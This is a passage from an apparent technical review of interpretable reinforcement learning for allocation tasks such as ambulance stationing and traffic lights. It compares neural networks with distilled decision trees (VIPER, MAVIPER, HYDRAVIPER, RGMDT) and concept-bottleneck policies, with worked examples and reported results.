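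Over 365 simulated days, average waiting times under the network were similar to those under four simple rules. One of the best rules serves patients who arrived on time, longest wait first, then late patients, then early ones. On more than 80% of the days, the network would have made exactly the same choices as this rule all day. The network was worse at clearing the waiting room after the 5 p.m. closing time.

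One likely reason is the discount factor of 0.99 per minute. During training, a penalty four hours away counted for only 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%, of its full size. The researchers also trained the network on penalties for the number of people waiting but judged it on minutes waited.

Changing the allocation rule made more difference than using the network did. The clinic's current practice is closest to reserving rooms and specialists in advance, and every version of that policy produced longer waits than serving patients as they arrived. When the researchers cut the clinic to four rooms and three specialists, where good allocation should matter most, the simplest rules still produced the shortest waits.

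Sun and colleagues trained the network only once for these main results, so another run might have done better. They also had one week of clinic data and did not check the simulator's waiting times against real ones. The study shows that this network failed to improve on the rules, but it does not rule out that another network could.

### Why a policy falls short

A policy can fall short of the best possible one because of its form or because of its training. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π, J* for the highest return any policy can achieve, and J_F for the highest return of any policy of form F, such as "trees with at most 16 leaves". The shortfall of a learned policy π̂ then splits into two parts:

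J* − J(π̂) = (J* − J_F) + (J_F − J(π̂))

The *representation loss*, J* − J_F, is the performance lost by restricting the policy to a particular form, even if training is perfect. The *learning loss*, J_F − J(π̂), is the further performance lost because training did not find the best policy of that form.

Suppose the best possible policy earns a return of 100. A neural network is large enough to represent that policy, but training produces a policy that earns 88. The best possible decision tree earns 95, and training produces a tree that earns 91.

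| | Best of its form | Learned | Representation loss | Learning loss | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 100 | 88 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Tree | 95 | 91 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The performance gap is 88 − 91 = −3, so the tree wins although its form is weaker.

Representation loss and learning loss have different remedies. More training cannot reduce a representation loss, so engineers would have to allow a bigger tree or give it better inputs, such as whether a bridge is open. They may be able to reduce a learning loss with more data, a better algorithm or another training run.

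Outside invented examples, J* and J_F are usually unknown. If a learned tree earns 60, the best tree earns at least 60 and may earn much more, so the result doesn't show that trees are bad at the task. Rudin makes this point about prediction. Standard methods build a tree one test at a time and may use 200 conditions where 5 would do just as well. When such a tree performs badly, we can't tell whether the cause is the limit on its form or the search method. For the same reason, Rudin objects to comparing CART, a tree-building algorithm from 1984, with a modern deep network and then concluding that interpretable models are less accurate.

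*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) provides a real counterpart to the worked example. The researchers distilled trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the tree earned 233 points, while the network it had learned from earned only 149. The researchers suspect that the network had overfitted. A large enough network could imitate the tree almost perfectly, so most of the network's 84-point deficit must be learning loss. In two tasks with simulated walking and running robots, the trees earned only about half as much as their networks (1,815 against 3,917, and 5,023 against 8,898). Either the 1,024-leaf limit or the training may explain this.

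A tree with 1,024 leaves is too large for a person to understand, so Ringer and Tokic also pruned their trees. In a version of LunarLander with finer controls, the full tree earned 237 points, a pruned tree with 121 leaves earned 137, and one with 32 leaves earned 206. A larger tree can copy any smaller one by repeating actions in its extra leaves, so the best 121-leaf tree must do at least as well as the best 32-leaf tree. If the 121-leaf tree's lower score reflects a real difference, the learning method failed to find the best tree of that size. Scores varied widely between attempts, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

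### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler and colleagues ran the largest comparison of policy forms, distilling existing networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and tiny neural networks. All the tasks involved a single agent, and none was an allocation problem.

One of their examples shows how simple such a policy can be. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and must rock back and forth to build up speed. With p for its position and v for its velocity, the policy calculates three numbers and takes the action with the highest:

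```
push left:   0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575
no push:    -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.630
push right: -0.763p +  8.237v + 0.054
```

When the car stands still at p = −0.5, the results are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it pushes right. When it is rolling left at v = −0.02, the results are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left and swings higher. A reader can reproduce the decision with a calculator, but the reason for the number 22.592 is less obvious.

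The researchers rewrote every policy as plain code of this kind so that they could fairly compare different forms by running time and file size, which they used as proxies for simulatability. The two measures can rank policies differently, since trees ran faster than networks, but a network's code was sometimes shorter than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters.

On simple control tasks such as the car, the small policies almost always matched the networks they imitated. On simulated robots and Atari games, they performed worse than the networks on average, even with the best training method. Some still did well, and fairly simple policies solved Pong and one of the robot tasks. Simplicity even helped in Pong, where the most complicated of the policies failed.

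No form was best in every environment. The best balance of return and simplicity came from a small network in LunarLander and from a tree in Pong. An engineer therefore cannot assume in advance that trees will lose the least performance.

Part of the shortfall came from training. In the simplest method, the student learns from situations that the expert encounters. A better method lets the student act and records what the expert would have done in the situations the student reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. Both methods used the same model forms, so the improvement must have come from a smaller learning loss. All the trees were also built with CART, which Rudin considers an unfair representative of interpretable models.

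The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Pong takes 20 numbers to describe. Seaquest, another Atari game, takes 180, and none of the small policies solved it. This is discouraging for allocation, since the positions and duties of Nashville's 26 ambulances already amount to dozens of numbers. But a well-chosen input such as "another free ambulance within 8 minutes of North" condenses many of them into one. The evidence is also thinnest for the hardest tasks, since only about 400 of the policies came from Atari games, compared with 35,000 from simple control.

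### A network and a linear model for the same ambulances

*Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* comes closer to measuring the performance gap for an allocation decision. It compares a neural network with a readable model on the same job, with everything else held constant. However, one central system controls the fleet and learns by imitation, so the method isn't multi-agent reinforcement learning.

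The system scores every possible pairing of an ambulance with a call or a waiting place, then picks the set of pairings with the highest total score. When only one call is waiting, it sends the ambulance with the highest score. In one version, the score is a weighted sum of inputs such as distance, the number of idle ambulances nearby and recent calls in the area. In the other, a neural network calculates the score from the same inputs.

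Both models learned from past emergency calls in San Francisco, for which the researchers had worked out the best decisions with hindsight. One training set contained 250 situations that arise when every earlier decision was the best one. The other, a mixed set, replaced 80 of these with situations that follow worse decisions. The researchers tested the models on two weeks of later calls, with either 50 ambulances, the real fleet size, or only 25. They compared the models with two common rules. Both rules send the nearest free ambulance, but one then returns it to a fixed base and the other to the nearest station.

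| Fleet | Model | Mean response time compared with fixed bases | Compared with nearest station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Network, mixed set, at night | 13.0% shorter | 8.0% shorter |
| 25 | Network, mixed set, in the afternoon | 7.3% shorter | 2.5% shorter |
| 50 | Network, mixed set, at night | 11.5% shorter | 14.8% shorter |
| 50 | Linear model, mixed set | 8% longer | 4% longer |

With 25 ambulances, the network beat the linear model regardless of the training set. The researchers argue that a small fleet makes decisions more complex, because one mistake can leave a whole district without cover. In the heart clinic, by contrast, the network performed poorly when resources were scarce.

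With 50 ambulances, the hindsight-only set worked better, and the best learned policies cut response times by up to 19% compared with fixed bases and 28% compared with nearest stations. Only the linear model trained on the mixed set did worse than the rules. The researchers conclude that this model was too simple to learn from so many situations that followed poor decisions. But the same linear form beat both rules when trained on the hindsight-only set, so a good linear policy exists for this fleet and training on the mixed set failed to find it. In the terms above, much of that failure was learning loss. With 25 ambulances, the network performed best with both training sets, which makes a representation loss more plausible there but doesn't prove one.

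These percentages matter because small delays can be deadly. The study cites Canadian research in which each extra minute before defibrillation reduced the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by 23%. If the same relationship holds over shorter delays, the 5 seconds that deep learning saved in the Nashville simulation would raise these patients' chance of survival by about 2%. Cardiac arrest patients are only a small share of all callers, but a service that gives up a few seconds for readability should expect a benefit in return, such as fewer errors.

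### Accurate predictions and good decisions

Most of the evidence that readable models can match black boxes is about predictive accuracy, which is different from decision quality. Suppose a service has one spare ambulance for two districts. North will have 1.0 calls per hour and East 0.6, so the ambulance should wait in North.

| Forecast | North | East | Average error | Where the ambulance waits |
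|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.0 | 0.6 | – | North |
| Model A | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.22 | East |
| Model B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 | North |

Model A is twice as accurate as Model B but leads to the wrong decision because its errors reverse the order of the two districts, while Model B is badly wrong about both districts but ranks them correctly. A large gain in accuracy may also change no decisions.

Ordinary training minimises prediction error without accounting for how the errors affect the resulting decision. The San Francisco researchers avoided this by training their models to reproduce good decisions instead of accurate forecasts. Decision-focused learning, which trains a forecasting model according to the decisions it leads to, has also been tested in a real health programme.

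Even if a readable forecasting model is as accurate as a neural network, it may not allocate ambulances as well. To find out, an ambulance service has to run both models through the whole decision process and compare the returns.

### Are there many near-equal policies?

Rudin's Rashomon-set argument, that a large set of near-equal models probably contains a simple one, gives a general reason to expect small gaps. For policies, the set has to be defined by return:

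R(ε) = { π : J(π) ≥ J* − ε }

Rudin's examples of simple models that match black boxes come from prediction. There is less evidence about policies, though some of it is encouraging. Kohler and colleagues cite a proof that a small tree can always represent an optimal policy in a certain class of mazes. However, the tree's tests combine several inputs, and Kohler and colleagues question whether a person would find such a tree readable. The proof also concerns only a single agent.

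The simulators above suggest that near-ties are common in allocation too. In the heart clinic, four simple rules and a network all produced similar waiting times. In the operating rooms, a one-line rule came within 2% of the network.

But the operating-room rule also left ten times as many urgent and emergency patients untreated. Policies with almost the same return can treat people very differently when the reward leaves something out. A hospital must therefore also check which patients fare worse under its chosen policy, whether that is the simplest one from a Rashomon set or the network.

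Coordination adds a difficulty that prediction doesn't have, because policies that work well in their own teams can work badly together. Suppose ambulances A and B cover two districts, North and South, with equal numbers of calls. Reaching a call takes 4 minutes if an ambulance is waiting in its district and 12 minutes if not. One team sends A to North and B to South, and another does the reverse. Both average 4 minutes. Now an engineer keeps A's network from the first team and replaces B's network with a simple tree from the second team. Both ambulances go to North, and the average rises to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 minutes.

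Each half came from an optimal team, but the two halves don't work well together. Engineers therefore cannot find a simple substitute for each agent separately and assume that the substitutes will work as a team. They need a simple policy for the whole team, or one for each agent that is chosen given what the others do.

Small errors also add up across a team. If each of twenty trees matches its network in 98% of decisions, and their errors are independent, all twenty match at once only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Many of these mismatches may be harmless, such as when two waiting places are almost equally good. Others could leave a district without an ambulance, but a tree's average agreement with its network counts both kinds equally.

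## Can small decision trees replace a trained team of networks?

In one traffic simulation, seven small decision trees kept queues shorter than did the networks they had learned from. In a simpler game where three agents spread out to cover three targets, trees of the same size did clearly worse than their networks. Both results come from distillation, using methods that build on VIPER, an algorithm for a single agent.

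### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) chose decision trees mainly because they wanted policies that software could check for safety. They started from a trained network because trees are hard to train directly. In one experiment, cart-pole, a moving cart must keep a pole upright. A method that trained trees without a trained network to learn from scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs, while their method, VIPER, scored 200 with a tree containing a single test.

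VIPER works in rounds:

1. Run the current student tree in the simulator and record the situations it meets. In the first round there is no student yet, so the expert network acts.
2. Label each situation with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. Add the labelled situations to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this collection, choosing situations more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
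5. Fit a tree to the training set with a standard program such as CART.
6. Repeat, then test the trees from all rounds and keep the one with the highest return.

The student chooses the actions itself, as in the better of the two methods Kohler and colleagues compared, so that it also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

The fourth step uses the expert's *action values*. Q(o, a) is the return the expert expects if it takes action a after observation o and then follows its own policy. V(o) is the value of the expert's own choice. The weight of a situation is the difference between that choice and the worst one:

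w(o) = V(o) − min over a of Q(o, a)

Suppose an ambulance becomes free on a quiet night when every district has cover. The values of the possible stations range from 9 to 10, so the weight is 10 − 9 = 1. On another night it is the only ambulance near North, and the values range from 2 to 10, so the weight is 8. VIPER draws the second situation eight times as often. A small tree has room for only a few tests, and drawing the second situation more often makes the training program more likely to use them on that kind of night.

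Bastani and colleagues give an example in which copying more of the expert's actions produces a worse policy. In one version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. It gets a reward of 30 for going through a door eight steps to the left, or 29.5 for reaching the right end, nine steps away. The expert walks left and goes through the door. A student that always walks left agrees with the expert in nine of the ten places it visits, but it walks past the door and earns nothing. A student that always walks right agrees in only one place out of ten but earns 29.5.

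The loss from an action is V(o) − Q(o, a), and Bastani and colleagues prove that a student's expected shortfall equals the expected sum of these losses along its own path. The first student's mistake at the door loses 30, and the second's mistake near the right end loses 0.5.

VIPER's weight is a rougher measure because it is always the loss from the worst possible mistake. If three stations are worth 10, 9.9 and 2, the weight is 8, even though a tree that confuses the best two loses only 0.1. The paper's performance guarantee also doesn't formally cover trees, because it requires a training procedure with properties that no procedure for trees has. For trees, VIPER is therefore a sensible heuristic whose performance has to be tested.

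### Small enough to check, or small enough to read?

The weighting made trees much smaller. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, they needed 127 and 3,459 nodes.

Software can easily analyze a tree of 769 nodes. Bastani and colleagues measured how far an input could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under 3 seconds per situation. A leading tool for networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four situations and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

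In a simplified version of Pong, researchers tried to prove that a 31-node tree would never miss the ball. The proof failed because the software found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge. They identified the part of the tree responsible, added one test at the top that chose a safer action in those cases, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. An ambulance service might like to prove that its policy follows a rule such as "never leave North without cover". It would first need a mathematical model of how the city responds. The researchers had such a model for the simplified game but not for real Pong.

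A tree must be much smaller for a person to follow than for software to process. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's large trees are not simulatable, meaning a person cannot work through them by hand, even though a computer can always list the tests behind an action. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly less than its network (4,014 against 4,189). *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER also does not find the best tree of a given size. Researchers who want readable policies therefore limit the depth and accept any loss in performance. The team methods below mostly use a depth of 4, which allows at most 16 leaves.

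### Why good trees can make a bad team

The obvious way to distil a team is to run VIPER once for each agent, which Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call IVIPER in *MAVIPER*. While one agent's tree is training, all its teammates are still expert networks. Engineers then replace every network with its tree, so each tree has teammates it did not train with.

Milani and colleagues tested this in a game with two defenders, two targets and one adversary. The defenders know which target is real, but the adversary doesn't. To succeed, the defenders must cover both targets at once. The researchers examined IVIPER's trees and found that both defenders relied mostly on the position of the real target. That is reasonable for a defender whose partner is an expert and will cover the decoy. When both defenders do it, they leave the decoy open, and the adversary can more easily work out which target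 is real.

Testing one tree at a time can miss this failure. Milani and colleagues use two ratios:

individual ratio = performance with one tree and expert teammates ÷ performance of the expert team

joint ratio = performance with trees for the whole team ÷ performance of the expert team

Suppose a team of expert networks succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes. If a tree replaces one expert, the team succeeds in 72, and if trees replace two, it succeeds in 32. The individual ratio is then 72/80, or 0.9, and the joint ratio is 32/80, or 0.4. In the real experiments, replacing one expert with a tree of depth 6 kept at least 75% of the expert performance in nearly every case, even with IVIPER. But when both defenders used IVIPER trees of depth 4 against a range of opponents, they succeeded in 33% of episodes. When Milani and colleagues trained the trees jointly, the defenders succeeded in about 77%.

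In MAVIPER, the joint method, all the students act together when they collect data, so each tree is trained on the situations that its real teammates create. MAVIPER also calculates the weight of each situation by averaging over everything teammates might do, rather than assuming they will follow the expert.

Third, the program grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a test to A's tree, it predicts what each teammate's finished tree will do in every training situation and drops the situations in which too few agents would choose correctly. If B's small tree will go to the wrong station on a certain kind of night, using one of A's few tests to choose correctly on those nights may not help much. When Milani and colleagues removed either the new weights or the predictions, the defenders did worse, especially as a team.

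These predictions take a lot of computing because the program has to train extra trees to estimate how the unfinished ones will turn out.

### Weighting situations by what the whole team could lose

HYDRAVIPER, the method that Chen and colleagues present in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, gets coordination more cheaply. It trains each tree separately but has all of them practise on the same situations, which it chooses according to the team's action values:

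w(o) = V̄(o) − min over joint actions a of Q̄(o, a)

The bars mean an average over the members of the team, and the minimum is now over everything the team could do together.

Suppose, for example, that the expert policy keeps ambulances A and B near North. The value of the situation is 10 if both stay and 9.5 if one leaves, because the other can manage alone. If both leave, the value falls to 2.

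| Method | What it considers | Weight for A's tree |
|---|---|---|
| IVIPER | A leaves, B follows the expert | 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 |
| MAVIPER | A leaves, averaged over B staying and leaving | (0.5 + 7.5) ÷ 2 = 4 |
| HYDRAVIPER | Both leave | 10 − 2 = 8 |

IVIPER treats this situation as unimportant for both ambulances, so both trees may get it wrong and leave North uncovered. HYDRAVIPER gives it a high weight in both trees' training. This makes coordination more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because each tree still receives only its own ambulance's observations.

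HYDRAVIPER also uses simulations more selectively. IVIPER and MAVIPER run the same number in every round, although the early students are poor and meet many situations that a good student would never see. HYDRAVIPER starts with a fixed number of expert runs. After each round, it counts the situations whose weight is close to zero, which add almost nothing to the trees' training, and runs only enough new simulations to replace them. In the traffic tests, each simulation had 125 steps, so 500 such situations would lead to four new simulations. This leaves more simulations for later rounds, when the students behave more like the final ones.

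After 100 rounds there are 100 candidate teams, and someone has to find the best. Testing all of them equally would waste simulations on teams that are plainly bad. HYDRAVIPER treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must discover which of several slot machines pays best. It next tests the team with the highest value of

average return so far + √(c × ln B ÷ n)

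where B is the total number of test runs, n is the number this team has had, and c is a constant, usually 4. With 5,000 test runs, each team first gets 18, which uses up 1,800. At that point the second term is about 1.4 for every team. For a team with 200 runs it has fallen to about 0.4, so a team gets many runs only if its average stays high. The remaining 3,200 runs therefore go mostly to the promising teams.

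The search for the worst joint action slows as a team grows. Seven intersections in the German city of Ingolstadt had 1,944 joint actions to check for every situation. Chen and colleagues divided the intersections into two groups, each with its own weights, which left as few as 72 joint actions in the larger group. This cut the running time by up to 47% without noticeably lengthening the queues. They tried grouping neighbours on the road map and grouping intersections whose actions most affected each other's action values. The second method did slightly better and sometimes grouped intersections that were not adjacent. Random groups gave much less reliable results.

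### Trees against their networks

Chen and colleagues tested HYDRAVIPER in two games and two traffic simulations, with trees of depth 4. In the first game, three agents must cover three targets without colliding, and the second is a version of the defender game. In the traffic simulations, each agent controls the lights at one intersection, and the limited resource is green time. The Cologne simulation has three intersections and 4,494 vehicles in the morning rush hour. The Ingolstadt simulation has seven intersections and 3,031 vehicles in the afternoon.

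The researchers repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | Expert networks | HYDRAVIPER | MAVIPER | IVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets: penalty (lower is better) | 122.67 ± 1.67 | 144.48 ± 2.67 | 144.35 ± 2.12 | 160.87 ± 4.31 |
| Defending targets: reward (higher is better) | 8.19 ± 0.50 | 7.72 ± 0.53 | 7.74 ± 0.82 | 6.94 ± 0.52 |
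| Cologne: queue length (lower is better) | 18.94 ± 2.49 | 16.72 ± 1.51 | 25.85 ± 5.22 | 22.06 ± 2.91 |
| Ingolstadt: queue length (lower is better) | 23.01 ± 1.10 | 19.77 ± 1.51 | 24.26 ± 2.54 | 21.51 ± 2.13 |

In Ingolstadt, queues were 14% shorter with HYDRAVIPER's trees than with the networks, and the two intervals do not overlap. In Cologne, queues averaged 12% shorter with the trees, but the intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the trees did about as well as the networks. The same applies to defending targets, where the trees' average was 6% lower.

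The trees did clearly worse than the networks at covering targets, with a penalty 18% higher. Chen and colleagues note that a good policy for this game must account for the positions of all the other agents and targets, which is hard to do with four tests. Stationing ambulances looks more like this game than like controlling a row of traffic lights, because the whole problem is to spread vehicles over an area. At an intersection, the queue is a good guide to what the lights should do next.

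MAVIPER had the longest average queues in both cities, longer even than those of the separately trained IVIPER trees, although the intervals overlap. Joint training helped in the games but apparently not in traffic, so engineers can't assume it will improve coordination on a new task.

HYDRAVIPER was the fastest of the three everywhere. These are average running times, once the expert networks were ready:

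| Task | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets | 41 minutes | 5.9 hours | 3.4 minutes |
| Defending targets | 34 minutes | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Cologne | 9.4 hours | 10.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Ingolstadt | 21.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 3.1 hours |

With a tenth of the simulations, HYDRAVIPER took 31 minutes for Cologne and 1.8 hours for Ingolstadt, and average queues rose to 18.77 and 21.87. Short run times make the trees easier to correct, because a traffic engineer who objects to a test can change the inputs and have a new set of trees the same day.

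The choice of training situations strongly affected the results. Chen and colleagues also fitted trees to the experts' own runs, without letting the students act and without weights. In Ingolstadt, those trees had an average queue of about 169, more than eight times as long as HYDRAVIPER's. Testing only this simple method would have led to the wrong conclusion that small trees cannot control these lights.

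Trees of depth 5 did slightly worse than trees of depth 4 on every task, although a deeper tree can represent any shallower one. The researchers suspect that they had too little data to train the deeper trees well. If so, the gap comes from learning rather than from a limit on what the trees can represent.

One of the Ingolstadt trees first checks whether more than one vehicle is waiting to turn left out of a side street. If so, most of the later tests concern the side street. If not, the tree mainly manages north–south traffic on the main road. Every test compares the number of vehicles in a queue with a threshold. An engineer who knows the intersection could check this tree in a few minutes.

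### How a tree can beat the network that taught it

A student tree with 16 leaves can outperform its teacher if the teacher's learning loss is large enough. The tests measure return rather than how closely the student matches the teacher, so a student that fails to copy some of the teacher's mistakes can do better.

Selection also helps the trees. The engineers start with one expert team, while HYDRAVIPER produces 100 student teams and keeps the one that performs best in the simulator. Some of those teams will differ from the expert in ways that happen to shorten queues. The final scores come from separate runs, so the improvement isn't just luck in the selection test. A third possible reason is that a small tree can't reproduce the network's odd reactions to rare situations, much as Ringer and Tokic suspected when their tree beat its network at landing a spacecraft.

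Nobody has tested which of these explains the Ingolstadt result. The expert there trained for 500 simulated episodes, and even the IVIPER trees had slightly shorter average queues, which suggests that the expert could have been improved. The result shows that small trees can beat this network. A better network might beat these trees, but trees trained to imitate it might also perform better.

A student needs a reasonable teacher. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) ran VIPER on 17 single-agent tasks with trees of at most 16 leaves. On cart-pole, where the maximum score is 500, the students averaged 367 and their teachers 306, but with three runs and standard errors above 100, the difference could easily be chance. On a task that involves crossing a dangerous three-dimensional grid, the teacher and student both scored 0. Vos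 and Verwer's own method, which trains a tree by trial and error without a teacher, scored 49 on that task, close to the 53 of a network trained by a different algorithm.

One of their tasks is a small allocation problem in which an administrator manages a network of computers that keep crashing, but can restart only one at a time. In two versions of the task, VIPER's trees matched their teachers almost exactly (1,709 against 1,708, and 1,727 against 1,727). In a third, the tree again matched its teacher, at about 4,840, but a network trained by the other algorithm scored 5,506 and a tree trained without a teacher scored 5,412. The VIPER tree's lower score came from its teacher and had little to do with the tree's size.

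Topin and colleagues point out that a distilled policy performs badly when the tree cannot approximate the expert network well, however good the expert is. The best network to learn from may therefore have a simple policy, even if another network earns a slightly higher return.

### A bound on what the trees can lose

All these comparisons depend on tests, and a service might want to know in advance how much performance a team of trees could lose. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, who are a different group from the one behind HYDRAVIPER, derive an upper bound:

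J(expert) − J(trees) ≤ O( √( ε ÷ (log₂(L + 1) − 1) ) × n × Q_max )

Here L is the maximum number of leaves in each tree, n is the number of agents, and Q_max is the largest size of the action values. The important quantity is ε, which measures how badly the situations in the same leaf fit together.

A leaf forces one action on every situation that reaches it. That does no harm if the same action is best in all of them. To measure this, Chen, Mei and colleagues treat the action values of a situation as an arrow and compare the directions of the arrows, using the *cosine distance*. It is 0 for arrows that point the same way and grows as they diverge. Suppose each situation has two possible actions, North and South:

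| Values in situation 1 (North, South) | Values in situation 2 (North, South) | Cosine distance | Effect of sharing a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 5, 1 | 0 | None, since North is best in both |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 0.006 | Loses 1 in one of them |
| 10, 2 | 2, 10 | 0.62 | Loses 8 in one of them |

The second row shows why this works better than counting agreements. The best actions differ there, but choosing one over the other makes little difference. In a team, an agent's vector also covers what its teammates might observe and do, so it has many more than two entries.

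The proof replaces the agents' policies with trees one at a time and adds up the losses, which is why n appears in the bound. If everything else stays the same, the bound for 26 ambulances is 13 times the bound for two.

The algorithm, also called RGMDT, is designed to make ε small. It groups situations with similar arrows, then searches for tests that separate the groups. Like MAVIPER, it grows the trees in turn and updates the action values to reflect what the other agents' trees already do.

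The bound assumes a finite number of observations and actions and a perfectly balanced tree, in which every path has the same length. It describes the best tree of a given size, so it covers the representation loss but not problems in training. The O notation also leaves out an unknown constant, so a service cannot use its own figures to calculate, for example, that trees would add at most five seconds per call.

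The paper is also inconsistent about how the number of leaves affects the bound. In the theorem, the logarithm divides ε, so a bigger tree has a tighter bound. In the discussion of the experiments, a similar logarithm multiplies ε. The proof derives step by step only that the loss from one agent's grouping is at most proportional to √ε × Q_max. This result is still useful because engineers can use it to see what to minimise. According to an appendix, cosine distance may break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This undermines the paper's description of the arrows as a metric space, but the derivation of the bound doesn't seem to need the inequality.

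In experiments with two or three agents chasing targets in a maze, RGMDT came close to the expert networks with as few as four leaves per tree, and it did better than MAVIPER. But its trees are harder to read than their size suggests. Each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, such as "0.6 × minutes to North − 1.3 × calls per hour is at least 0.8". When the researchers switched to CART's single-input tests, the average reward fell from 42 to 26 and the team no longer completed the task. The four-leaf trees therefore perform well partly because they use tests that few dispatchers could work out in their heads.

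### From seven intersections to a city

As far as Chen and colleagues knew in 2025, the seven intersections in Ingolstadt were the largest coordinated team for which anyone had produced interpretable policies. Networks have controlled 2,510 traffic lights in a single simulation. If each of Nashville's 26 ambulances were an agent choosing among the 36 waiting places, a group of two would have 36² = 1,296 joint actions, fewer than Ingolstadt's 1,944. A group of three would have 46,656, so HYDRAVIPER would have to divide the fleet into about 13 pairs. Its weights would not reflect any mistake that is harmful only when three ambulances make it together. Larger groups might be possible with a faster way to find the worst joint action, or with regions as agents, as in the Nashville study.

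None of these experiments had people read the trees. Chen and colleagues say their evaluation does not show whether the trees help people understand the policies, and that finding out would require user studies, which are part of the question of how operators decide.

The team's behaviour may be hard to understand even if each tree is readable. Seven trees with 16 leaves each have only 112 leaves in total, which an engineer could read in an afternoon. But the corridor's behaviour at any moment depends on which leaf each intersection has reached, and there are up to 16⁷, or about 268 million, combinations. Many of them never occur, and distant intersections may hardly affect each other. Still, no tree contains an explicit rule such as "let the next intersection clear first". HYDRAVIPER's coordination comes from the situations its trees were trained on, so the reader has to infer how the trees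 work together.

It is sometimes easy to see from the trees how agents divide their work. In the defender game, someone comparing MAVIPER's two trees could see that one defender mostly watched the first target and the other mostly watched the second. With 26 trees, a dispatcher would need software to preview the fleet's next moves, and that software would work just as well with networks. At that size, the trees' remaining advantages are that an engineer can correct a single line and a computer can check a rule about the policy much faster than it could for networks.

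## Can a policy be trained to give its reasons as part of deciding?

Distillation fits a simpler policy to the behavior of a trained network. Engineers can instead build a readable step into the policy before training, so that every decision passes through it. That step can be a list of named facts, a short program or a rule in plain English. How much it helps explain a decision depends on the rest of the computation, which often still includes a neural network.

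### Facts that a dispatcher can correct

A *concept bottleneck* divides a policy network into two parts. The first estimates *concepts*, which are facts that an expert has named, such as "minutes until another ambulance could reach North". The second uses these estimates to choose an action. Grupen's test for coordination used networks of this kind.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of robots this way to play tag. The defending robots, which all run the same network, must tag the attackers before any of them reaches a goal. The concepts are whether an attacker is close enough to tag, which strategy the attackers are using, which attacker to chase, and the direction and distance of each attacker. With two robots on each side, this comes to 13 numbers. During training, a program supplies the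 true values, and the network maximises

usual training objective − error in the estimated concepts

In the "hard" version, the second half of the network sees only the concepts. In the "soft" version, it also sees some unnamed numbers, the *residual*, which can carry whatever the concepts leave out. The soft version had no concepts for direction and distance, so its residual had to carry that information. These are the shares of games that the defenders won:

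| Game | No concepts | Soft | Hard | Hard, with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 51% | 83% | 84% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 55% | 74% | 80% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 32% | 78% | 86% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 10% | 25% | 95% |

In simulation, the hard version won far more often than the plain network. But the comparison favours the hard version, because it was trained on the true values of useful facts, while the plain network learned only from the reward. The plain network also played badly, and on the real robots it drove in circles and kept trying to tag regardless of what the attackers did. A fairer comparison would be with a network that learns to estimate the same facts but doesn't have to base its actions on those estimates.

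The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, so the hard network's estimates got worse and its team won 5 of 20 games. When a program replaced every wrong estimate with the true value, the team won 19 of 20.

A dispatcher could make the same kind of correction. Suppose ambulance A has just become free on the north side of the river, and the first half of its network produces these estimates:

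| Concept | Network's estimate | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for another free ambulance to reach North | 7 | 19 |
| Calls per hour expected in North | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minutes for another free ambulance to reach East | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the second half is the two-test tree for stationing ambulances, which counts a district as covered if another free ambulance is within 8 minutes. North and East both seem to have cover, so the tree sends ambulance A to South. The dispatcher knows that the bridge is closed and that the other ambulance would need 19 minutes to reach North, so she changes the travel time from 7 minutes to 19. North now has no cover, and more than one call per hour is expected there, so the tree stations A at North. The dispatcher has supplied a fact and left the choice of action to the policy. If the software keeps the new value, later decisions will use it too.

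However, ambulances B and C make their own estimates. If B's network still treats the bridge as open, A and B will act on conflicting information, so the software has to pass her correction to every network that uses the bridge's status.

Correcting only some of the facts may not help. When Zabounidis and colleagues corrected the real robots' estimates of range, strategy and target but not of direction and distance, the team won 4 of 20 games, one fewer than with no corrections. Correcting only direction and distance gave 16 wins. Correcting range and target as well gave 12, although with so few games that drop could be chance. The 19 wins also required corrections from a program that never tired or made mistakes. A dispatcher could correct one or two facts about a closed bridge, but not 13 numbers per vehicle every few seconds.

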